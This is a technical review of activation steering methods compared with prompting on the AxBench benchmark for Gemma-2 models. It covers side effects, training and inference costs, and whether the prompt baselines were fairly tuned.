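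Seven of the 11 measures don't need a language model as a judge. The less resource-intensive tests use all 500 concepts, with 20 questions each, and the more intensive ones use 50 concepts.

All-layer PSR's average loss over the 11 measures was 11% of their range on Gemma-2-2B and 12% on Gemma-2-9B. A related test on 50 text concepts suggests that relevance and fluency together contribute only about 2.5 of those percentage points on the smaller model and 1.4 on the larger one. These shares are approximate because the concepts aren't identical, but most of the measured damage seems to affect abilities that the steering score doesn't include.

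No activation steering method beat the prompt on both the concept score and this average. The average weights all 11 measures equally, which is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. Each time, they checked whether any other method, at any tested strength, had both a higher concept score and less damage than the prompt. No method did in 99.83% of cases on Gemma-2-2B and 99.92% on Gemma-2-9B when all sets of weights were equally likely. These figures dropped to 88.61% and 92.07% when most of the weight fell on a few measures.

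Someone who cares most about the concept could still reasonably choose all-layer PSR. The ranking also depends on which side effect is measured, particularly on the smaller model. Needless refusals are the clearest exception to the general pattern, because methods that avoid them often do no better, or even worse, on the other measures.

On Gemma-2-2B, weak steering with some methods raised accuracy on MMLU. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the improvement came from the particular direction, not from small disturbances in general. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that concepts overlap inside the model, so that steering toward one also changes abilities that seem unrelated to it.

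## Training data, tuning and running cost for each concept

Steering toward a new concept by prompting takes one call to a language model. Making a steering vector with AxBench's original protocol takes 144 examples, a training run and 70 trial answers. HyperSteer and FLAS skip this work for new concepts, but only after training on about 16,000 others. These steps cost little money, often cents per concept. The larger burdens are GPU time and the need for access to the model's internals. Once a model is running, a short prompt costs only slightly more than a vector.

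The table lists what each method needs. Where a cell gives two figures, they are for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B unless otherwise noted. A "vector" here is a list of numbers the same length as one activation, roughly 2,000 on the smaller model.

| Method | Examples per concept | Training per concept | Factor search per concept | One-off work per model | Trained parameters | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
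| Prompt | 0 | None | None | None | 0 | No |
| LoRA | 72 | Yes | None in the original AxBench tests, 14 factors in the RePS tests | 72 runs (168 on Gemma-3) in the RePS tests | About 32 vectors | Yes |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 | About 666 trillion operations | 14 factors | Some tuning | 1 vector | Yes |
| RePS vector | 72 pairs | 5–8 minutes | 14 factors | 72 runs (168 on Gemma-3) | 1 vector | Yes |
| HyperSteer | 0 | None | Yes | Training on 16,000 concepts | 2.62 or 9.17 billion | Yes |
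| FLAS | 0 | None | None | Training on 16,000 concepts | 97.6 or 255 million | Yes |
| PrOSV | 72 | Yes | None | One grid search per layer | 1 vector and 1 factor | Yes |
| All-layer PSR | 72 and a steering prompt | Yes | Yes | Some tuning | About 52 or 84 vectors | Yes |
| Filtered autoencoder features | 0 | About 6 seconds to score a feature | Yes, up to 400 answers | A trained autoencoder | 0 | Yes |

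The LoRA figure assumes rank 4 and one square weight matrix in each of four layers. PSR has two vectors and one extra number in every layer. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2 9B has 42.

Sharing one network across concepts takes more storage than keeping a separate steering vector for each, even for 16,000 concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, that many vectors would have fewer than 40 million parameters in total, while FLAS has 97.6 million and HyperSteer has 2.62 billion. The extra size is justified only if the networks steer better or handle concepts that nobody has trained a vector for.

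### What one new concept costs

Training a ReFT-r1 vector for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, takes 144 examples. According to Stanford NLP, each example costs less than $0.00006, so the full set costs less than $0.009. The actual cost is probably about half that, because gpt-4o-mini only has to write the 72 positive examples. The 72 negative ones are ordinary answers from the model being steered, and all concepts share them.

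The next step is to search for a steering factor. The model answers five selection instructions at each of 14 factors, producing 70 answers of up to 128 tokens each, or at most 8,960 tokens in total. Each answer needs three ratings from the judge, made in separate requests, so grading all 70 takes 210 requests. If one request costs about as much as writing a training example, the judging costs around $0.013, which is more than the training data. A user who only wants a working vector can skip AxBench's other 70 answers, which are for the test.

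ReFT-r1 also needs a separate set of about 72 more examples per concept to set the steering strength. AxBench multiplies the vector by the steering factor times the concept's highest detection score on that set. Sun and colleagues point out that the HyperSteer versions that take the instruction into account don't need this step.

For RePS, the 72 ordinary answers must respond to the same instructions as the steered ones, so the shared negatives can't be used. Wu and colleagues generated the ordinary answers with the model being steered. Training took 5 to 8 minutes per concept, and generating the evaluation answers took less than 5 minutes at the 128-token limit. At that rate, training the vectors for one 500-concept subset would take 42 to 67 hours on a single GPU, and training 16,000 vectors would take eight to thirteen weeks.

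PrOSV learns its factor during training, so it doesn't need the 70 answers and 210 ratings, but it still needs the examples and the training run. PSR doesn't reduce the set-up work at all. The version in *Steer Like the LLM* that matches activations needs a steering prompt to copy, so its set-up requires everything that prompting does, plus examples and training.

Jin and colleagues object that prompting needs more resources than it appears to, because AxBench uses gpt-4o-mini, a more capable model than the one being steered, to write each prompt. This is true, but the trained methods use gpt-4o-mini much more, to write 72 answers per concept. When Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on Gemma-2-2B's own answers instead, the steering scores were lower. They suspect either that Gemma's answers were worse or that the judge favours text from its own model.

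Full finetuning, which adjusts every weight, was too expensive to test properly in the original benchmark. Stanford NLP ran it on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model, where it scored 0.637 and 0.714.

### Tuning before the first vector

Researchers have to choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data before training any vector for the benchmark. For the RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues tried all 24 combinations of two batch sizes, two learning rates, three training lengths and two dropout rates. They tested these at three layers on Gemma-2, which took 72 runs for each pairing of edit and loss, and at seven layers on the Gemma-3 models, which took 168.

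Each run covered three concepts, so 72 runs produced 216 trained vectors. Training them at 5 to 8 minutes each would take 18 to 29 hours on one GPU. If every vector also went through the usual 140 trial answers, the judge graded about 30,000 answers before the benchmark began. For 500 concepts, tuning adds less than 50% to the training time, but someone who wants a vector for a single concept would spend over 200 times as long on tuning as on training. They could reuse the published settings if they steer the same model. Wu and colleagues put the total at about 1,000 runs, although 72 runs for each of nine pairings on each of two Gemma-2 models would already come to 1,296.

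Wu and colleagues chose settings using only three concepts. They drew ten at random, trained RePS vectors for them, and kept the three whose scores followed the ten-concept average most closely. Using RePS vectors to choose the concepts may have slightly favoured RePS. When they repeated some runs with identical settings, the best scores differed by up to 0.05, so the grid search can't reliably separate settings whose scores are closer than that. These limitations don't inflate the published results, which come almost entirely from other concepts, but a better search might have found better settings.

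The choice of layers searched may matter more. The search covered layers 7, 9 and 10 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 16, 20 and 24 of Gemma-2-9B, and the best settings were then applied to the benchmark's layers. The vectors at layer 20 of the small model and layer 31 of the large one therefore use settings that were not tuned at those depths. RePS did worst relative to the prompt at these two layers. The original ReFT-r1 results also fell there, so the depth itself is probably the main cause, but some of the remaining gap could come from poorly suited settings.

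Bao and colleagues have to tune the factor's learning rate and starting size for PrOSV, but after their grid search, later vectors don't need a factor search. Separate factor searches may still take less compute than the grid search for a handful of concepts, but clearly not for thousands.

### When a shared network becomes cheaper

HyperSteer's training set has about 16,000 concepts with 72 examples each, or 1.15 million examples. The examples cost less than $0.00006 each, or under $70 in total, and Stanford NLP has already released them. FLAS uses the same set. On Gemma-2-2B, it overtook the published prompt score as its training data grew from a subset that would have cost at most about $8 to one that would have cost at most about $24. Most of the expense is therefore computation.

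Sun and colleagues measured it in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. Training one ReFT-r1 vector took about 666. They then trained HyperSteer on sets of different sizes, each time stopping when its loss on ten test concepts matched the average loss of separately trained vectors. With c concepts in the training set, the cost per concept was close to

87.7 + 1521.1 · exp(−0.0034 · c)

With 100 concepts this comes to about 1,170 TFLOPs per concept, so HyperSteer costs nearly twice as much as separate vectors. With 1,000 it is about 138. Setting the expression equal to 666 gives the break-even point:

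c = ln(1521.1 / (666.3 − 87.7)) / 0.0034 ≈ 284

For more than about 284 known concepts, one HyperSteer network would take less computation than a separate ReFT-r1 vector for each.

This calculation doesn't apply to someone who wants HyperSteer for concepts it has never seen. Its score on held-out concepts depends on training with the full set, which takes 16,000 × 87.7, or about 1.4 million TFLOPs. The same computation would train roughly 2,100 ReFT-r1 vectors. Separate vectors therefore take less computation for a user who expects to need fewer concepts than that, though each vector needs its own examples and training run.

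Both break-even points are probably too low for the published HyperSteer, which made three full passes through its training data instead of stopping when the losses matched. But the published version also steers much better than ReFT-r1, so the extra training had some benefit. The figures also leave out tuning and the factor search.

Jin and colleagues don't give FLAS's training cost in TFLOPs, but counting the answers processed in training allows a rough comparison. FLAS trains for at most 80,000 steps with 32 examples each, which makes 2.56 million answers. A RePS vector on Gemma-2-2B goes through its 72 pairs 18 times. Each pair has two answers, and the loss needs both with the vector added and with its direction removed, so the total is

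72 × 18 × 4 = 5,184 answers

By this count, FLAS takes as much training as about 500 RePS vectors. An imitation vector on the same model needs only six passes over 72 answers, or 432 in all, so FLAS takes as much training as about 5,900 of these. The count leaves out the extra computation in FLAS's own network, which would raise FLAS's total, and its early stopping, which would lower it.

Neither network transfers to another model. To steer Qwen3-4B, Jin and colleagues had to train a new version of FLAS with 134 million parameters for up to 60,000 steps. A steering prompt is plain text, so a user can try it on a different model immediately.

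### Slower answers from HyperSteer and FLAS

Shared networks also add computation every time the model answers. Jin and colleagues measured this on one A100 graphics card, timing input processing and the generation of each token separately.

| Model and method | Reading the input (ms) | Each new token (ms) | A 128-token answer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, no steering | 35.0 | 34.1 | 4.4 |
| 2B, HyperSteer | 124.1 | 34.8 | 4.6 |
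| 2B, FLAS | 55.1 | 51.8 | 6.7 |
| 9B, no steering | 57.0 | 57.2 | 7.4 |
| 9B, HyperSteer | 182.3 | 57.9 | 7.6 |
| 9B, FLAS | 93.6 | 79.5 | 10.3 |

The last column adds up the other two for an answer of AxBench's usual length. HyperSteer more than triples the time before the first word, but it computes its vector only once, so the whole answer takes 3% to 4% longer. However, it has to keep a second network about as large as the model itself in memory. FLAS needs far less memory but recalculates its edit for every token, which makes answers 52% slower on the small model and 39% slower on the large one. Jin and colleagues expect better code to reduce the slowdown per token to 25–30% on the small model and 18–22% on the large one.

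Fixed vectors had no measurable effect on speed in the same test. The test didn't include a prompted model.

### How little a prompt adds in a long conversation

In a July 2025 blog post, Zhengxuan Wu of Stanford NLP argued that activation steering saves too little memory and compute over prompting to matter when conversations run to thousands of tokens, though its supporters often present this saving as an advantage. A steering prompt uses memory because the model has to store the prompt's keys and values, and compute because every new token has to attend to them. Wu's comparison assumes that a steering vector and a prompt steer equally well.

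For the extra computation per new token, he uses this formula:

extra share = x · (2dₖ + dᵥ) / (C · (2dₖ + dᵥ) + 4H²)

Here x is the length of the steering prompt, C is the length of the whole context including the prompt, H is the model's width, and dₖ and dᵥ are the sizes of a key and a value. For a model with seven billion parameters, Wu sets H to 4,096 and both dₖ and dᵥ to 64. The percentages in his text don't match those in his table, and neither set matches the formula.

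| Prompt and context, in tokens | Wu's text | Wu's table | Recalculated from his formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 512 | – | 0.20% | 0.014% |
| 400 of 512 | – | 1.56% | 0.11% |
| 50 of 4,096 | – | 0.03% | 0.014% |
| 400 of 4,096 | – | 0.24% | 0.11% |
| 50 of 16,384 | 0.0001% | 0.008% | 0.014% |
| 400 of 16,384 | 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.11% |

The figure in the text is too low by a factor of more than 100. The recalculated share also hardly changes with context length, because 4H² is about 67 million and the other term in the denominator reaches only 3 million at 16,384 tokens. From Wu's table, a reader would wrongly conclude that a prompt takes relatively less compute as the conversation grows.

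The formula counts only 64 numbers per key, which is the size for a single attention head. Across all its heads, a model of this width typically has keys and values of about 4,096 numbers each. The term 4H² also omits the feed-forward layers, which take about twice as much computation as that term covers. With both corrections, a 400-token prompt adds roughly 2% to the computation at 4,096 tokens and 1.2% at 16,384, while a 50-token prompt adds about 0.2% at both lengths. These shares are larger than Wu's, but few users would notice them.

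Memory is simpler, since the prompt takes up the same share of the stored keys and values as it does of the context. At 16,384 tokens, this is 0.3% for a 50-token prompt and 2.4% for a 400-token one. Wu puts both below 1% at that length, but a 400-token prompt falls below 1% only in contexts longer than 40,000 tokens.

AxBench's conversations are much shorter. The steering prompts that Jin and colleagues print are 60 to 100 words long, or perhaps 100 tokens. With a 20-token instruction and a 128-token answer, such a prompt takes up about 40% of the context. Under the corrected formula, it adds only about 0.6% to the computation per new token.

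A steering vector adds much less compute by Wu's formula, about 0.0002%. LoReFT and PrOSV add none while the model writes its answer because they edit only the prompt. All-layer PSR needs one dot product and one addition in every layer, which adds about 0.012% by the same formula, almost exactly as much as a 50-token prompt.

A LoRA adds no computation at inference once the user has merged it into the weights, but Wu and colleagues note that merging is impractical for a service that offers many concepts at once. Such a service has to swap LoRAs in and out as requests arrive, which takes extra computation, whereas with prompts it only has to send different text.

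## Whether the prompts in these comparisons were tuned

The prompts that steering methods are compared against on AxBench were not tuned. For each concept, gpt-4o-mini writes one steering prompt from a fixed template, and AxBench scores the answers that prompt produces, without trying alternatives or revising the prompt after a bad answer. By contrast, AxBench searches over 14 factors for each concept when it evaluates steering vectors, and the trained methods are also tuned before that search.

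Beating this prompt therefore doesn't show that a method would beat a well-tuned prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, the leads of HyperSteer (0.016) and all-layer PSR (0.045) are so small that picking the best of several prompts could plausibly erase them. Prompt tuning is less likely to erase the larger leads on Gemma-2-2B, partly because a model that small may not follow any prompt well.

### The template and a prompt it produced

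Stanford NLP's template asks gpt-4o-mini to write a prompt that will guide another language model. It gives four instructions:

- The prompt should direct the model to include content related to the concept, whose description fills a slot in the template.
- The answers should refer to the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context".
- The prompt may include examples that reinforce the behaviour.
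- gpt-4o-mini should return only the prompt.

gpt-4o-mini has only the label to work from, because the template has no slot for the 72 training examples, the judge's criteria or a trial answer from the steered model. This is awkward when the label is something like "numerical references or identifiers".

The second instruction also fits the steering score rather poorly. An answer that ignores the question scores zero, and a concept that looks out of place usually gets a concept rating of 1 instead of 2. Someone who wrote the template with the judge's criteria in mind would probably have asked the model to mention the concept naturally while still addressing the question.

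Stanford NLP prints one of the resulting prompts, for the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". It tells the model to "highlight positive sentiments and describe enjoyable experiences" even when they seem unrelated to the question. It suggests that the model might describe how a sunny day brings joy if the user asks about the weather, or reflect on teamwork if the topic is work. The prompt only describes these answers and doesn't include a complete question with a complete answer.

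Asked how natural selection works, Gemma-2-9B began with "It's fascinating to think about how nature constantly tinkers and refines itself", compared natural selection to a sculptor at work, and explained the shapes of birds' beaks until it hit the token limit. The judge gave the answer 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other ratings, so the steering score was 1.5. The answer is good, but its cheerful tone is the only trace of the concept. Anyone trying to get enjoyable experiences into the text would read it and make the prompt more explicit, perhaps by asking for a specific pleasant moment in every answer, but AxBench has no step for revising a prompt after reading the answers.

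### The search that other methods get

The same appendix shows how much the choice of steering factor can matter. On the same question and concept, a ReFT-r1 answer at a factor of 0.2 explained natural selection through children in a playground and scored 0 for the concept, so its steering score was 0. At a factor of 1.0, ReFT-r1 described a meadow full of birds and sunset colours, and the answer scored 1.2. Factor selection is meant to find the second setting and discard the first. If a steering prompt is too weak, by contrast, its low scores count towards the average.

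Stanford NLP did no such search for finetuning in the original benchmark either. It scored one randomly chosen generation for both prompting and finetuning, reasoning that these methods have no factor to vary. A prompt has no numerical factor, but its wording can make a request stronger or weaker, much as changing a steering factor does. For example, it can ask for a passing mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or for an answer built entirely around it.

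Stanford NLP tuned the finetuning methods' settings beforehand on ten concepts. For LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, the listed batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths make 40 combinations. The list of tuned methods covers only those that require training, so it doesn't include the prompt template. Stanford NLP may have tried several wordings informally, but it reports no such comparison.

The later methods PrOSV and FLAS each get a single attempt at test time, just as the prompt does, because PrOSV needs no factor search for a new concept and FLAS uses one strength for all concepts. But Bao and colleagues chose PrOSV's settings for each Gemma model and training loss from a grid of 192 combinations, based on the steering score on three concepts. The equivalent for prompting would be to try many templates on those three concepts and keep the best.

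### What an equal contest would look like

For a method with a factor search, an equal contest needs hardly any new machinery. Factor selection would work just as well with a list of prompts in place of the list of factors:

1. Have gpt-4o-mini write 14 prompts for the concept, ranging from a light request to a very insistent one.
2. Let the model answer the five selection instructions with each prompt in front, which makes 70 answers.
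3. Keep the prompt with the highest average steering score.
4. Score that prompt on the other five instructions.

The last step matters because five answers are a small sample. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.45, the average of five has a standard deviation of about 0.20. The best of 14 equally good prompts would then score about 0.34 too high by luck. Testing the chosen prompt on new instructions removes that error, as it does for steering factors.

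Writing fourteen candidate prompts costs about a tenth of a cent per concept, or 50 cents for all 500 concepts. This estimate uses the 93-token average of the prompts that Bao and colleagues generated and the gpt-4o-mini prices given by Stanford NLP, $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Generating and rating the trial answers would cost about as much as in a factor search.

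How much the search would gain depends on how much the candidates differ. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality among prompts for the same concept, and σ the standard deviation of single-answer scores. If both are normally distributed, choosing the best of 14 on five answers gives

expected gain = 1.70 · τ² / √(τ² + σ²/5)

The number 1.70 is the average of the largest of 14 draws from a standard normal distribution. With σ at 0.45, the formula gives these gains:

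| Spread between prompts (τ) | Expected gain in steering score |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nobody has measured τ in these papers, but when Bao and colleagues scored their own prompts on Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation was 0.23. If this is the spread between concepts, as with their other results, it includes differences between concepts, noise from scoring only a few answers, and any differences in prompt quality. So τ must be below about 0.23 and is probably well below that.

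Even so, a spread of about 0.08 would be enough to erase PSR's lead of 0.045 on this model, and a spread of 0.05 would be enough to erase HyperSteer's lead of 0.016. Both values are plausible, but if gpt-4o-mini writes much the same prompt every time, τ could be close to zero and the search would gain nothing. This is one reason to ask for candidates that differ in insistence instead of running the same template 14 times.

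The calculation also covers only selection. A better template could raise the quality of all 14 candidates, and the formula doesn't count that.

A fair comparison should arguably let the prompt use the training data too. Trained methods learn from 72 answers that contain the concept, while the prompt includes only a label for it. Adding a few of these answers to the prompt would narrow that difference without any training.

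### Who ran the prompt again

Most of the papers compare their methods with the prompt scores from 2025, at least on the Gemma-2 models. Several also ran prompts themselves.

| Paper | Prompt scores in its Gemma-2 comparison | Prompt runs of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (RePS) | Same as the 2025 figures | Tests of answer length, and both Gemma-3 models |
| Sun and colleagues (HyperSteer) | Same as the 2025 figures for held-in concepts | Held-out concepts |
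| Jin and colleagues (FLAS) | Copied from the AxBench and HyperSteer papers | Six case studies |
| Bao and colleagues (PrOSV) | Copied from AxBench | A check on Gemma-2-9B, and Qwen2.5-32B |
| *Steer Like the LLM* (PSR) | Copied from AxBench | A breakdown into the three ratings |
| Jafari and colleagues (MetaSteer) | Their own, averaged differently | All models tested |
| Yang and colleagues (SteerScope) | Their own, with prompts from DeepSeek-V3.2 | Both Gemma-2 models |

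For PrOSV, Bao and colleagues wrote a new set of steering prompts, but they used the Gemma-2-9B run only to check that their version of the method worked. The result was close to the published score, and their results table kept the published figure. Only the Qwen score of 1.060 comes from their own prompts.

The copied prompt scores and the new PrOSV scores come from slightly different judges. Stanford NLP ran gpt-4o-mini at a temperature of 1.0, while Bao and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0.01 to make its ratings more repeatable. The close match in the check run suggests that this difference hardly affects the averages. FLAS's longer answers are a more serious mismatch.

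The reruns show that the published average is reproducible, since a fresh batch of prompts from the same recipe scores about the same over many concepts. But prompts for the same concept may still differ in quality. The good and bad drafts could fall on different concepts in each batch and still give the same mean, so choosing the better draft for each concept could still produce a large gain.

Yang and colleagues changed the prompting recipe more than anyone else by having a different model write the prompts. All-layer PSR kept its lead, but switching the model that writes the prompts doesn't amount to searching for better ones.

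### Evidence on stronger prompts

According to Stanford NLP's historical notes, researchers proposed steering vectors for language models in 2022 as an alternative to expensive finetuning and "unreliable prompt optimisation". AxBench tests vectors against finetuning but not against prompt optimisation. The prompt scores from Stanford NLP and from Bao and colleagues come from one generated prompt per concept, and *Steer Like the LLM* reuses Stanford NLP's scores. So none of the three reports an AxBench score for an optimised prompt, and the evidence on what would make a prompt stronger is indirect.

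Worked examples look like the most promising addition. In AxBench's training data, an instruction averages 17 tokens and an answer about 100, so three complete examples would add roughly 350 tokens to a 93-token prompt. They would show the model how a good answer combines the concept with the question, and how gpt-4o-mini, which is also the judge, interprets a vague label. Trained methods already have this information. However, a small model might copy the subject matter of the examples into unrelated answers.

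Prompt placement mattered a lot in the RePS suppression test, where a system prompt scored about twice as high before the user's message as after it. That result doesn't show which position is better for adding a concept. AxBench puts the steering prompt before the instruction, and the Gemma-2 models have no separate system prompt. Qwen2.5-32B has one, but Bao and colleagues left it at its default text, so the steering prompt presumably went into the user's message. Moving it could change the score on this model, where PrOSV leads by only 0.042.

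Repeating the request after the question would be another easy variation, but it probably wouldn't help much on AxBench, because the instructions and answers are so short that the steering prompt is always close to the text the model is writing. Reminders might help more in long conversations.

*Steer Like the LLM* reports that paraphrasing one instruction to be sycophantic changed the model's activations, though that would not necessarily change the score. The paper's persona test has five such instructions for each trait, so scoring them separately would be an easy first check of how much the wording matters.

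In the format tests, adding single-layer PSR to a plain instruction raised compliance, which suggests that the instruction alone doesn't produce as much compliance as the model is capable of. Clearer wording might achieve part of that increase, but it's also possible that only editing the activations can.

In automatic prompt optimisation, a program proposes prompts, scores the answers, rewrites the best candidates and repeats. *Steer Like the LLM* mentions such methods in its survey of earlier work but doesn't use one for its AxBench baseline. On AxBench, the program would optimise for scores from the judge, gpt-4o-mini, so it could favour prompts that raise those scores in ways a human reader wouldn't value. Factor selection has the same weakness. Using a second judge for the final scores would help to catch this.

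A more insistent prompt could also make some answers worse. Suppose a prompted answer gets 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a steering score of 1.2. If stronger wording raises the concept rating to 2 but lowers the instruction rating to 1, the score is still 1.2. If the original answer misses the concept, the same wording could raise the score from 0 to at least 1. Most of the gain from tuning would therefore have to come from concepts that the first draft of the prompt fails to introduce. A second draft could help most in cases like the six failures that Jin and colleagues picked as case studies, which all have a concept rating of 0.

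### The case for the plain prompt

AxBench's prompting baseline is reasonable for many purposes. Most people who want a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge write a sentence or two. Stanford NLP stresses that its baseline goes further, since a language model first expands the concept into a fuller prompt for the steered model. The prompts that Bao and colleagues generated this way averaged 93 tokens and are probably longer and more careful than what a typical user would type.

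Searching for a prompt with 70 trial answers and a judge gives prompting the same kind of help that steering methods already get when papers report that they beat prompting. The search does make prompting less simple, and a researcher could fairly object to it, since simplicity is a large part of why people use prompts. But the prompt it finds is still plain text, which the user can read, edit and try on another model.

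The strongest reason to doubt that tuning the prompt would change the ranking is that Gemma-2-2B seems to follow written instructions less well than Gemma-2-9B, and better wording might not fix that. Tuning would have to raise the prompt's score by almost a fifth to erase all-layer PSR's lead of 0.140 on the 2B model.

A steering method that beats AxBench's prompt has beaten a competent first draft. Beating a well-tuned prompt may be too much to expect of these methods, but the comparisons don't test that.
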